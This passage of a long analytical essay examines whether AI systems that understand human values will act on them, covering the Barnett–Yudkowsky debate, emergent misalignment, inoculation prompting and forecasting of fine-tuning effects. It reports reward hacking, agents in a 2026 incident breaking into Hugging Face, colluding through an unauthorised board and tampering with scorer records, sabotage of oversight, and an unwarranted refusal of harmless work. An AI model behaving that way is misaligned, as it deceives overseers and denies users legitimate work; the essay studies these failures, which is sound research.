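So Yudkowsky did make a claim about understanding in 2008, though a narrower one than critics usually attack. Language models are some evidence against it. Legg had replied that we are surrounded by moral discussion, in soap operas, political debates and phone calls from friends who have just broken up with someone. In such conversations, people often ask what somebody would have wanted if she had known the truth, so learning how they answer would help a system predict what people write. Its answers could still be poor where reflection would lead people to new conclusions. But Yudkowsky thought that programmers with an accurate model of human moral reasoning might need little more work to turn it into an idealised version, if they wanted to.

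### The genie

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), gave the distinction its slogan in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". His opponents argued that an AI must either be too stupid to understand "be friendly", and so too stupid to harm us, or smart enough to understand it, and so easy to instruct.

Bensinger answered that the understanding comes too late. In his account, people first write a fairly simple program, the seed, which then improves itself until it is superintelligent. They have to specify its goal at the start, when neither they nor the seed can say exactly what "friendly" means. The superintelligence will eventually understand what they meant, perhaps better than they do, but by then it has the goal they wrote, and that goal gives it no reason to adopt the one they intended. They can't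 ask the superintelligence how to write the seed, because it doesn't exist yet.

This genie fully pursues the goal in its code, so it isn't disobedient, but it doesn't care what the programmers intended when they wrote that code.

The logic is sound, but its practical importance depends on the order in which machines acquire abilities. Bensinger thought a seed AI needed only to be a competent programmer, so it could start improving itself while it was still poor at moral philosophy and at interpreting instructions. Language models, however, could discuss what "friendly" means while they were still far too weak to take over anything. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues has conceded that neither of them expected machines to command language as well as GPT-4 does before they matched people at science in general.

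Developers can therefore use a machine's understanding of language while they are still deciding how to train it or its successors. They still have to get the machine to act on that understanding, but Bensinger's reason for thinking the understanding would come too late to help is now much weaker.

### Barnett's case

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett built on this in an essay of October 2023. His argument has five steps.

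1. MIRI's researchers never thought that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values.
2. They did describe a separate problem, value identification, which is to obtain a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones.
3. They said that this problem was hard, mainly because human values are complex.
4. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and get a verdict roughly as good as an average person's.
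5. Value identification has therefore turned out to be easier than MIRI suggested, and its researchers should think that the whole problem of aligning AI is somewhat easier too.

The first two steps differ because a machine might understand our values thoroughly and still lie about them or refuse to answer, which would make its knowledge useless to anyone trying to specify a goal. Barnett claims that GPT-4 provides this knowledge on request, not that it cares about human values.

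For the third step he relied on MIRI's own publications. In a 2016 paper, Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a talk the following year, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and said it was pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. GPT-4 doesn't make that kind of mistake. In his reply to Barnett, Soares accepted that GPT-4 can work out what to do when a woman in labour needs to get to hospital and the car has a flat tyre.

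Soares said he had never considered this the hard part. He said the difficulty is finding concepts that stay safe when a powerful system optimises for them, which takes much more than good answers to ethical dilemmas.

### Predicting a preference and having one

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people will give a thumbs-up. He distinguished an AI's predictive model, its picture of how things are and what will happen, from its preferences, which determine the outcomes it acts to bring about. A poker player can have a detailed model of how much her opponent wants to win without wanting him to win. Yudkowsky thinks getting something into the predictive model is straightforward in theory and that the hard part is getting it into the preferences.

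On this view, the complexity of human values matters because people would have to get that complexity into the preferences. Yudkowsky compared GPT-4's good predictions to better ball bearings for someone building a perpetual motion machine. The machine would need low-friction bearings, but friction in the bearings is not the main reason nobody can build one. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4 and so hadn't worded his older explanations to prevent this misunderstanding.

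Barnett was right to protest that Yudkowsky was answering a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. A judge that people can consult is more than knowledge hidden inside a machine, though less than a preference. The ball-bearing comparison is consistent with such a judge being part of a solution, but implies that having one helps very little. That conclusion comes mostly from the choice of comparison. Better bearings bring a perpetual motion machine no closer because the machine is physically impossible, but nobody has shown that a safe AI is impossible.

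### The Outcome Pump

Barnett's critics could also object that an average person's judgment is too low a standard for a function that a superintelligence will maximise. He answered that Yudkowsky's writing had implied this standard, mainly citing a 2007 essay.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. A man in a wheelchair uses it to try to save his mother from a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so he uses a photograph and a scanner to specify that she should get as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

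The wisher wanted her alive, unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her family. He would prefer that the dog didn't die fetching help, but would accept it. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish smaller than "an entire human morality" is safe. He also wrote that a long but finite description would cover all the judgments a person would make. Barnett took this to mean that a function reproducing one ordinary person's judgments would supply what the wish had left out.

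In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to find human values hard to understand or predict. He wrote that the essay was about how complex human values are, which matters because those values are what people would have to get an AI to *want*. He also said that the example was not about an AI.

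That is literally true, since the Outcome Pump understands nothing and wants nothing. But readers had good reason to apply the story to AI, because in another essay that year Yudkowsky wrote about people making wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI". One reader also objected that the note relies on a distinction that doesn't quite work, because the complexity in question is the length of the shortest complete description, which is closely related to how hard something is to learn to predict. If human values are complex in this sense, they should be hard to learn for any purpose. Language models seem to have learned a good deal of that complexity, so if giving an AI good preferences is still very hard, complexity can't be the whole reason.

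Barnett and Yudkowsky continued the argument under the note. Barnett held that a good judging function would make people's task easier. Instead of making an AI care about something complicated, they would only have to make it care about that function, which they could connect to the AI directly.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can do this, because the function has to exist as something physical. Suppose it is a person who presses a button to show approval. An AI that experiments to find out what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett thought people could keep control of the judge, because evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it, and because they could monitor the AI with tools that have no goals of their own.

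### Phoning a friend

One participant in the 2023 discussion restated Barnett's point in terms of length, and Barnett accepted the summary. A full description of human values would be very long, but a program can now include the short instruction "call GPT and ask it what's good", so the goal that people have to get into the AI is much shorter than before.

Bensinger replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction. People could already phone a moral philosopher, he argued, and nobody thought this solved any part of the problem. Anyone who considers GPT-4 a breakthrough would have to explain how we can use it in a way that we couldn't already use a person.

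He got two answers. One was that telephoning a person fails mainly because the person is less intelligent than the AI she is supposed to guide. The other was that she would lack the context for each decision and would be far too slow to consult about all of them. A language model that is part of the AI and shares its knowledge and train of thought need not have either problem. These are good answers to the comparison, because they show that such a judge could be far more useful than a person on the telephone. But they don't explain what would make the AI accept the judge's verdicts.

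Some arithmetic shows when the shorter description would help. Suppose that it takes a million bits to write out human values and 1,000 bits to specify "whatever this model calls good". If nothing steers the AI's goal, the chance of hitting even the shorter description by luck is 1 in 2^1,000, or about 1 in 10^301, which is hopeless. If developers can steer the goal precisely, the longer description is no great obstacle, since they already train networks to compute very complicated functions. The saving matters only between these extremes, where developers have enough control to give an AI a simple goal but not a complicated one. (Even then, the same model may make unwanted goals simpler to specify too.)

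Barnett and his critics disagree mostly about how much control developers have, and neither the old essays nor GPT-4's answers to ethical questions can settle that.

### What a correct answer can show

The same difficulty affects the test in which Turner asked a language model about molecular smiley-faces. Paul Crowley, replying under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, pointed out that developers had trained the model to produce answers that people rate highly, not to maximise smiley-faces, so its answer would naturally be that nobody wants tiny smiley-faces. Yudkowsky would have expected the same answer, so Crowley thought it was silly to present it as a refutation.

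Others objected that Crowley was assuming that training by reward produces a system that seeks reward. Turner has argued that it doesn't generally do so, and may just strengthen whatever habits led to reward in the past. One reader compared this to evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced creatures that mostly want other things. Another argued that "what people rate highly" is a complicated category that depends on human values, so by the logic of the 2008 post, the model should have learned a distorted version of it. The reply was that failing to work out what people will rate highly would be a lack of ability, which Yudkowsky had never predicted of a powerful AI.

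Crowley was right that the answer is little evidence of what the model pursues. A system pursuing good outcomes would reject the molecular smiley-faces, and so would one pursuing only good ratings. But the second system could not get good ratings without knowing what people count as a smile, so either way the model has learned something about the concept. This supports Turner against anyone who reads the post as predicting that models wouldn't understand the concept. Crowley's own hypothesis also has a weakness. It predicts good behaviour for as long as the system is too weak to control its own ratings, so good behaviour during that time can't count against it.

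In 2023, Turner had asked Yudkowsky why he thought that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any. The network learns to predict text in pretraining, but we can't infer from this what kind of processing develops inside it. Turner said he knew of no basis for being confident that GPT-4 "only predicts", though he didn't claim that it has motives like ours. He also said that when developers succeed in changing how a model behaves, they get real evidence about their control over its motives.

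Another participant answered that "predictor" describes only the network's output, a probability for each possible next word. He would not say an AI had values in a meaningful sense until it was roughly as capable as a person, including at acting on its own. That position is coherent, but anyone who holds it can't treat GPT-4 as an example of a system that knows our values and doesn't share them.

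A reader of the 2024 note proposed a definition that people can test without looking inside the network. A system *knows* how to behave properly if it does so when it has a suitable incentive, and it *cares* if it does so in whatever circumstances people can actually put it in. Language models usually behave properly when someone simply asks them to, so in this sense they care to some degree. People can't use the definition to detect a system that is waiting for a better opportunity, but they can use it to look for cases where a system knows how to behave properly and doesn't.

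### Models that act against intentions they can state

There are now clear cases. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gives models programming and AI research tasks and scores the results automatically. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores without doing the work, by exploiting faults in the scoring code or undermining the set-up of the task. METR had tried out the tasks on people and AI systems beforehand to make sure the instructions were clear.

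The models understood what the user wanted. They showed awareness that their behaviour went against the user's intentions, and they disavowed cheating when asked. METR concluded that they seemed "misaligned with the user's goals".

This comes close to Bensinger's slogan, though a model that correctly describes the user's intentions when asked may not have been using that knowledge while it worked. Similarly, a person absorbed in winning a game might admit afterwards that she had violated its spirit. Either way, the model's correct answer did not guarantee that it would act on the user's intentions.

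NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes a study in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic built versions of common tests that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. But NIST counts any violation of the tester's intent as cheating, so its account shows how the models behaved but not whether they understood that intent.

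The most serious case so far happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out long tasks by itself.) METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a method of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheated results, sometimes by tampering with records.

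At least one agent noticed that another agent had apparently uploaded harmful material, described the upload as malicious and refused to join in.

The agents' efforts to deceive the scorer suggest that they could tell a result the scorer would accept from an honest one. But METR's 2025 cases are stronger evidence that agents knew they were defying their users. This test was about breaking into computer systems, so the agents may have found it harder to tell the task from the offence than they would in ordinary programming. The investigation was also brief. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the copy of the report published by beSpacific (2026).

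The incident also shows how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour. The Decoder, reporting before the investigation, wrote that the agents had broken in to steal the test answers. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Both motives fit the break-in, so the investigators needed the agents' messages and reasoning to choose between them. METR had already called for companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training produces them.

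These events count in Yudkowsky's favour in his dispute with Barnett about the judge. He had predicted that a system would look for whatever really controls the approval it receives, and the agents at Hugging Face spent days doing much the same with an automatic scorer. Barnett had in mind a better judge, overseen by people and other tools. Still, anyone who plans to use a model's verdicts as a target now has to show how the judge would stay reliable when a system searches for ways to influence it.

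### How often models do what people mean

None of these cases shows how models usually behave, because investigators write reports about failures and the impossible tests gave models no honest way to succeed. Most requests to a language model have no scorer to exploit. When someone asks for help with a letter or a recipe, the model almost always acts on the intended meaning, including many unstated conditions. Barnett was describing this behavior when he wrote that GPT-4 carries out intended instructions in practice, which Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump could not have done.

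The difference may come from training. Pretraining and human ratings reward a model for responding as people would want. Developers have since trained models heavily on tasks with automatic scoring, and researchers who tested such models in a range of settings concluded that this training causes them to exploit flaws in their instructions. If that is right, the same model could act on what people mean in conversation and pursue a high score in a programming task. A small comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is consistent with this, since how often they cheated depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A system that pursued one fixed goal everywhere would probably be less sensitive to wording.

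But METR's concern has grown since 2025. Its *Progress Report* (2026) covers a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge, at least on a small scale. When judging incidents, METR considers how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond what its user intended. Occasional failures matter more when agents can do more, so a low failure rate is less reassuring for a system with access to a company's computers than for one that drafts letters.

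### Which of the five claims this affects

The two kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the 2008 argument.

| Claim in the 2008 post | Models' good answers about values | Models acting against intentions they can state |
|---|---|---|
| Many concepts fit any finite set of examples | Do not affect it | Does not affect it |
| Inductive bias settles which concept a system learns | Show that the concept can end up close to ours on familiar cases | Suggests that a similar choice arises for goals |
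| The examples lack information about new kinds of case | Weaken it for cases that people have written about | Does not affect it |
| Good behaviour while weak does not show the right concept | Do not affect it | Supports a related claim, that good answers do not guarantee good conduct |
| A perfect concept of "smile" would be a disastrous goal | Suggest that people could specify a better goal | Gives a mild example of a system pursuing a sign of success |

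Suppose developers reward a model whenever its program passes an automatic check. If the check is good, "write the program the user wants" and "pass the check" earn the same rewards, so the rewards alone don't settle which goal the model will pursue. It may understand the difference perfectly and still learn to pursue the second. The problem is worse if the model can exploit faults in the check during training, because "pass the check" then earns more.

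The underdetermination argument applies to what a system pursues as well as to what it understands, so understanding a concept correctly doesn't guarantee that the system will pursue it. A better grasp of human concepts still makes the problem easier to work on. Developers can ask a model what the user intended, compare the answer with what the model did, and reward the model when the two agree. This will help only in the cases they check, and only if the model answers honestly.

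## When a model is trained further on a few examples, which concept does it pick up?

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining. By the logic of the 2008 argument, it should therefore be worse at fixing a concept's boundary, because fewer examples rule out fewer concepts. But the network has already learned many human concepts from text before fine-tuning begins. If it only has to choose among a million of these, twenty yes/no examples could be enough, because twenty halvings reduce a million candidates to about one. The examples would only have to select a concept the network already has, not convey the whole of it.

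### Wentworth's hope

John Wentworth worked out this idea in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He imagined a model that predicts people by simulating every molecule in their bodies. The model would contain all the information about human values, but no simple part of it would correspond to them, so nobody could pick them out and use them as a goal. Likewise, no simple part of a molecular simulation of a forest would correspond to trees. Yet some real networks do represent trees simply, sometimes with a single neuron. Wentworth explained this by the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he thought that networks trained to predict might come to represent human values in a similarly simple way.

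Developers would then train the system on data about what people want, such as their ratings of its answers. Such data are always a proxy for human values, since people sometimes give high ratings to things that are bad for them. Wentworth hoped that the data might be too noisy to reveal the difference between the two. A learner that already had a model of human values could then score well by using those values as "a proxy for our proxy", and might never switch to a model of the rating process, which would score slightly better.

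This works only if the data are good enough to point towards human values but too poor for the network to learn how people produced them. Wentworth warned that this range of data quality "may not even exist". He gave about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict would end up with a simple counterpart of human values, and a 10–20% chance that further training would then pick it up. He gave the whole path roughly a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. In a later comment he raised the 70% to at least 85%, but explained that this estimate concerned the things people care about. He was less sure that human values themselves are a natural abstraction.

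He expected deception more than any other failure, though he didn't necessarily mean deliberate lying. Developers who try many training methods and keep whatever seems to work will tend to keep systems that appear to do what people want.

One reader argued that a network trained on human writing will also have concepts of what various groups of people *say* about their values. If developers collect their data by asking people, those concepts will match the data better than the values themselves. Wentworth largely agreed, and said this was why he expected the path to fail even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true.

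### When two concepts fit every example

Suppose a network could learn either "what helps the user" or "what the user rates highly", with starting odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the first. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two concepts give to its label. In most conversations, the helpful answer is also the one the user rates highly. Both concepts give that label the same probability, so the ratio is 1, and after a million such examples the odds are still 4 to 1.

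A single example on which the two concepts disagree shifts the odds far more. Suppose labels are wrong 1% of the time, and a labeller marks a flattering answer that harms the user as bad. That label has a probability of 99% under the first concept and 1% under the second, so the odds rise by a factor of 99, to 396 to 1.

This assumes a labeller who can see the harm. If the label comes from the flattered user, it will probably be "good", and the odds become 4 to 99, or about 25 to 1 against the intended concept. So developers need both to include separating cases and to get the labels for them from a source other than the rating process they are worried about.

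The same calculation shows how noise could help, as Wentworth hoped. Suppose that where the two concepts disagree, the labels match what the user likes only 60% of the time. Each label then changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the rival needs a lead of four labels to overturn odds of 4 to 1, which takes about twenty such cases on average. Noise therefore delays the wrong choice, but a large training run would probably contain more than twenty of these cases.

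Real networks only approximate Bayesian inference, but a few examples can have large effects on them too. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested how an open model with 30 billion weights, fine-tuned on one kind of task, behaved on another. For most pairs of tasks, including 6 examples of the second kind among 650 completely changed how the model generalised, though for some pairs it made much less difference.

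The program that learned to go right instead of seeking a coin is an early example of the same problem. In 2022, AI researchers called such failures goal misgeneralization, because the system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for a goal its trainers didn't intend. That program had to form its goals from moving shapes on a screen, while a language model starts further training with many more concepts already learned.

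Whether the model's existing concepts help depends on how likely it is to favor the intended one before it sees the examples. In the discussion of Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, one participant argued that what matters is how simple the intended goal is *relative to its rivals*, given everything the model knows. A better model of the world makes human values easier to specify, but it makes everything else easier to specify too.

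Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its starting odds. A weak model might need 1,020 bits to describe "what helps the user" and 1,018 for "what the user rates highly", which gives odds of 4 to 1 against the intended goal. A better model might need only 20 and 18 bits, but the odds would still be 4 to 1 against because the difference is still 2 bits.

The participant also worried about a much larger group of alternatives to the intended goal, the many long-term goals that could lead a system to scheme. All of these would fit the examples, and together they might be more likely than the intended goal even if each was unlikely.

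This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a short description of human values is enough by itself, but it doesn't show which outcome is more likely. The participant thought the success of language models was some evidence that plain prediction is easier to specify than human values, but left open whether prediction is also easier to specify than a goal that leads to deception.

### From insecure code to general malice

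Fine-tuning experiments give some idea of which concepts networks readily pick up. In the best-known one, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python programs, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the original study, training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational.

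At least two concepts fit all 6,000 examples. One is "write insecure code when someone asks for a program", which is how most people would describe the training. The other is "be malicious". Every example is about programming, so the examples don't distinguish between the two. The model learned "be malicious" to some extent.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the resulting models with 44 questions meant to draw out misaligned answers. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. Training on good advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

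The OpenAI team then looked for the cause inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many separate features, and compared the features before and after training. The most important was one they call the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers. When they weakened it in the misaligned models, the answers became less malicious.

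In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the features' likely origin and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reward, using a grader that gave higher scores to wrong answers. The training included no examples of malicious answers. A score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, yet the models again became broadly misaligned. A few produced written reasoning that referred to a "bad boy persona". The researchers concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the network already has a representation of it.

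This is close to the mechanism Wentworth described, except that it selected the wrong concept. It also fits the argument about relative simplicity. For a network trained on many stories about villains, "play the villain" may be a shorter description than "be helpful, except that your code has security flaws". Nobody has measured these lengths directly, so this is a guess.

A few examples can also reverse misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, almost all of the misalignment disappeared. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although health is unrelated to programming. These results give some support to the idea that a few good examples can select "be good", but the examples may only have brought back what GPT-4o learned during its long training as a helpful assistant, before it was taught to write insecure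 code. The model retrained on health advice also continued to write insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

Unlike all of these trainers, real developers don't set out to teach a model something bad, but their data do contain mistakes. In the OpenAI experiments, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. Training by reward can also teach a model to cheat. Models that learned to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment, but they deceived people more and were more willing to sabotage oversight. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported broad misalignment in a model that had learned to exploit faults in its reward. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) counts that study as an observation of such generalisation "in the wild".

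A model can pick up concepts other than villainy. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on old names for birds then acted as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A list of old bird names fits both "use the old names for birds" and "write as someone would have written then", but the second also applies to every other subject.

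### The same examples with a different description

If the examples fit several concepts, trainers may be able to change which one the model learns without changing the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when people asked about other things. But when the researchers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English and still often used capitals.

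The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. The researchers added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data, including one of insecure code. Models trained this way were much less malicious once the instruction was removed, though those trained on insecure code still wrote it. They had learned something much closer to the narrow concept people would use to describe the examples.

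Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training on them changes the model as a whole less. Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful assistant would write insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. But if the assistant has been instructed to be malicious, a helpful one that obeys might also write insecure code half the time, and the same program would leave the odds unchanged. This could also explain why insecure code had no wider effect when the original study presented it as educational.

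The meaning of the instruction matters. A sentence that closely resembled a successful instruction, but didn't mention flaws in the code, failed to prevent the misalignment. In another experiment, the researchers used an instruction that made sense only to a model that knew an invented fact. It worked only after they had taught the model the fact. The models were evidently using what they knew to interpret the examples.

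One of the three datasets contained nothing harmful, only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these made the model somewhat malicious, while training on popular tastes did not. The instruction about an evil assistant prevented this too, which led Tan and colleagues to suggest that the model had treated the odd answers as malicious. Hardly anyone would see a love of bad recorder music as an example of malice.

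Trainers can partly check an instruction beforehand. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that an instruction works better if it strongly produces the unwanted behaviour in the model before training. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions meant to produce misalignment often failed to do so, possibly because the untrained model refused to follow them. The best of ten alternatives told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

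The method also has side effects. Instructing GPT-4.1 to speak Spanish also made it learn capital letters less well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that harmless prompts can still trigger misalignment if they happen to resemble the training instruction. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that telling one of their treated models "You write insecure code" could make it broadly malicious again, and they couldn't explain why.

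Trainers also need at least a rough idea of what they want the model not to learn. They do not need every detail, since one instruction about malice worked on three very different sets of data. But someone training a model on old bird names would have had to think of the nineteenth century before writing an instruction to keep the model from picking it up.

### Human concepts that nobody chose

Critics of the 2008 post can point out that the concepts in these experiments, such as a villain and a nineteenth-century writer, are recognisably human. The OpenAI researchers could trace the villain to the kind of text that features such characters. The model picked a concept that people can name in a word, out of the vast number of rules that agree with 6,000 insecure programs. This fits poorly with the picture of a learner whose concepts would be alien to us. It also helps trainers, who can write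 an English instruction to steer a model away from a concept only if English has words for it.

Defenders of the 2008 argument can reply that the trainers didn't foresee which concept the model would pick up. Yudkowsky had warned about this mismatch, since someone who wants a model to write insecure code usually doesn't want it to recommend bank robbery. The OpenAI researchers make much the same point when they say that people describe the training and the result with different concepts.

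Some of what a model picks up in fine-tuning is harder to name than a villain. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13. It said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model clearly knew the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. When a worried parent wrote that they had accidentally locked a child in a room, Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as an amusing riddle.

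Developers assemble fine-tuning data from many separate collections, each intended to teach one kind of behaviour. Murray and colleagues argue that such a collection shows that a behaviour should occur but rarely marks the full boundary of *when* it should. If all the programming examples use formal language, a model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. This is the same kind of error as in the tank story, but with real data. The researchers used an automated search to find such cases, so their results don't show how common the failures are in ordinary use. Most of the failures persisted at only slightly lower rates when the researchers rephrased the questions, so they weren't just the result of particular wording. For Tülu 3, a model whose developers have published its training data, the researchers traced several failures to particular patterns in the examples.

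In other cases people can name what the model learned but can't find it in the examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on 8,747 examples that had been screened by both people and language models and seemed to have nothing to do with Ronald Reagan. The model mentioned Reagan in 9.4% of its answers about its favourite leader before this training and in 98.4% afterwards. The researchers had built the data to have this effect, using a method from earlier studies, but someone who had only read the examples would have had no reason to expect it.

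The experiments support a weaker version of the 2008 argument than many of its readers had in mind. Pretraining makes some concepts far more likely than others, and many of the likely ones are human. Several of these can still fit the same examples, and the one the model learns may be broader than the trainers intended or may depend on a feature they hadn't noticed. This is less alarming than an endless number of alien concepts, because people can sometimes guess the alternatives and add examples that rule them out, though that doesn't help with alternatives nobody has thought of.

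### Predicting the choice before training

If researchers could predict which concept a model would learn from a set of examples, underdetermination would matter much less in practice. The examples alone still wouldn't determine the concept, but researchers would know enough about the model to work it out. Several groups tried to make such predictions in 2026.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) report the most regular results in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They trained five models, from four families, to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field and measured how often the behaviour appeared in others. When they plotted the rate in one field against the rate in another, after a standard mathematical transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line. The line was similar across models and training settings. Someone who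 knows how often a model gives unsafe medical advice can therefore estimate how often it will give unsafe advice about home repairs.

The researchers tested this by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the line to the others, and predicting the left-out model's behaviour. The predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in that behaviour for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice. Unsafe behaviour spread less when the researchers trained only the last three layers of a network than when they trained only the first three, with a shallower line in all ten pairs of fields they tested. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference to the slope. The usual methods of restraining a model during training also made little difference.

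These predictions require a model that has already been trained further and a behaviour that the researchers have already named. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried to do without the further training. They took the model before any further training and averaged the internal activity that the examples produce in it. They then added this average to the model's activity while it answered test questions, and looked at how its answers changed. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

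| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method does well on pandas and the UK. For Reagan, it gets the direction right but badly underestimates the size of the change, and for New York it predicts a rise where the model's preference nearly vanished. The researchers tried various strengths for the added activity and reported the best result in each case. Nobody could choose the strength that way before knowing the outcome, so even the successes probably overstate how well the method predicts.

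The broadest test so far is in *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which uses more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would make a particular kind of misbehaviour noticeably more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception. The researchers scored forecasters on how often they gave a higher probability to a case in which the misbehaviour increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1.

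Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 after reading a sample of the examples. On a test where half of the answers were yes, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, which is about chance. These models can describe sycophancy in detail, but they can't reliably predict which examples will teach it to another model. When models predicted the results of their own training, they did slightly worse than chance.

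A purpose-built system scored 0.80. One language model investigates the data and reports anything in them that might corrupt a model, and another rates how strongly the data push a model towards each kind of misbehaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with the record of earlier training runs. The researchers tested the system on data it hadn't seen and on models more capable than any it had learned from, as developers would have to use it. On the half-and-half test it was right 69.7% of the time.

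The formula relies almost entirely on one rating, which measures how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of *any* kind. So the system is better at identifying data that will cause misbehaviour than at predicting which concept the model will learn from them. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and trained each model on only 1,000 examples. When they used the system to clean up a real training dataset, the resulting models did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

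The system can also forecast only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has named in advance. The researchers suggest that later versions could estimate whether a set of data will cause any misalignment, including kinds nobody has named. Even such a version might not have flagged the list of old bird names, since a model that writes as if it were the nineteenth century isn't necessarily misbehaving.

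## Does a learned concept hold up when a system searches for its best instance?

Researchers test a model's grasp of a concept with ordinary questions, but a model could pass every such test and still have a concept that fails when a system searches for the case that fits it best. Testers choose cases without knowing how the model will score them, so they find its mistakes about as often as the mistakes occur. A system that searches for the highest score is more likely to choose a case if the model has overrated it. For example, a machine built to produce as many smiles as possible would have good reason to make molecular smiley-faces, which nobody would come across by accident.

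### How selection favours mistakes

Suppose a system has to choose one of many plans. Each plan has a true value, which the system can't see, and a score, which is the true value plus an error. The true values and the errors are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system picks the plan with the highest score.

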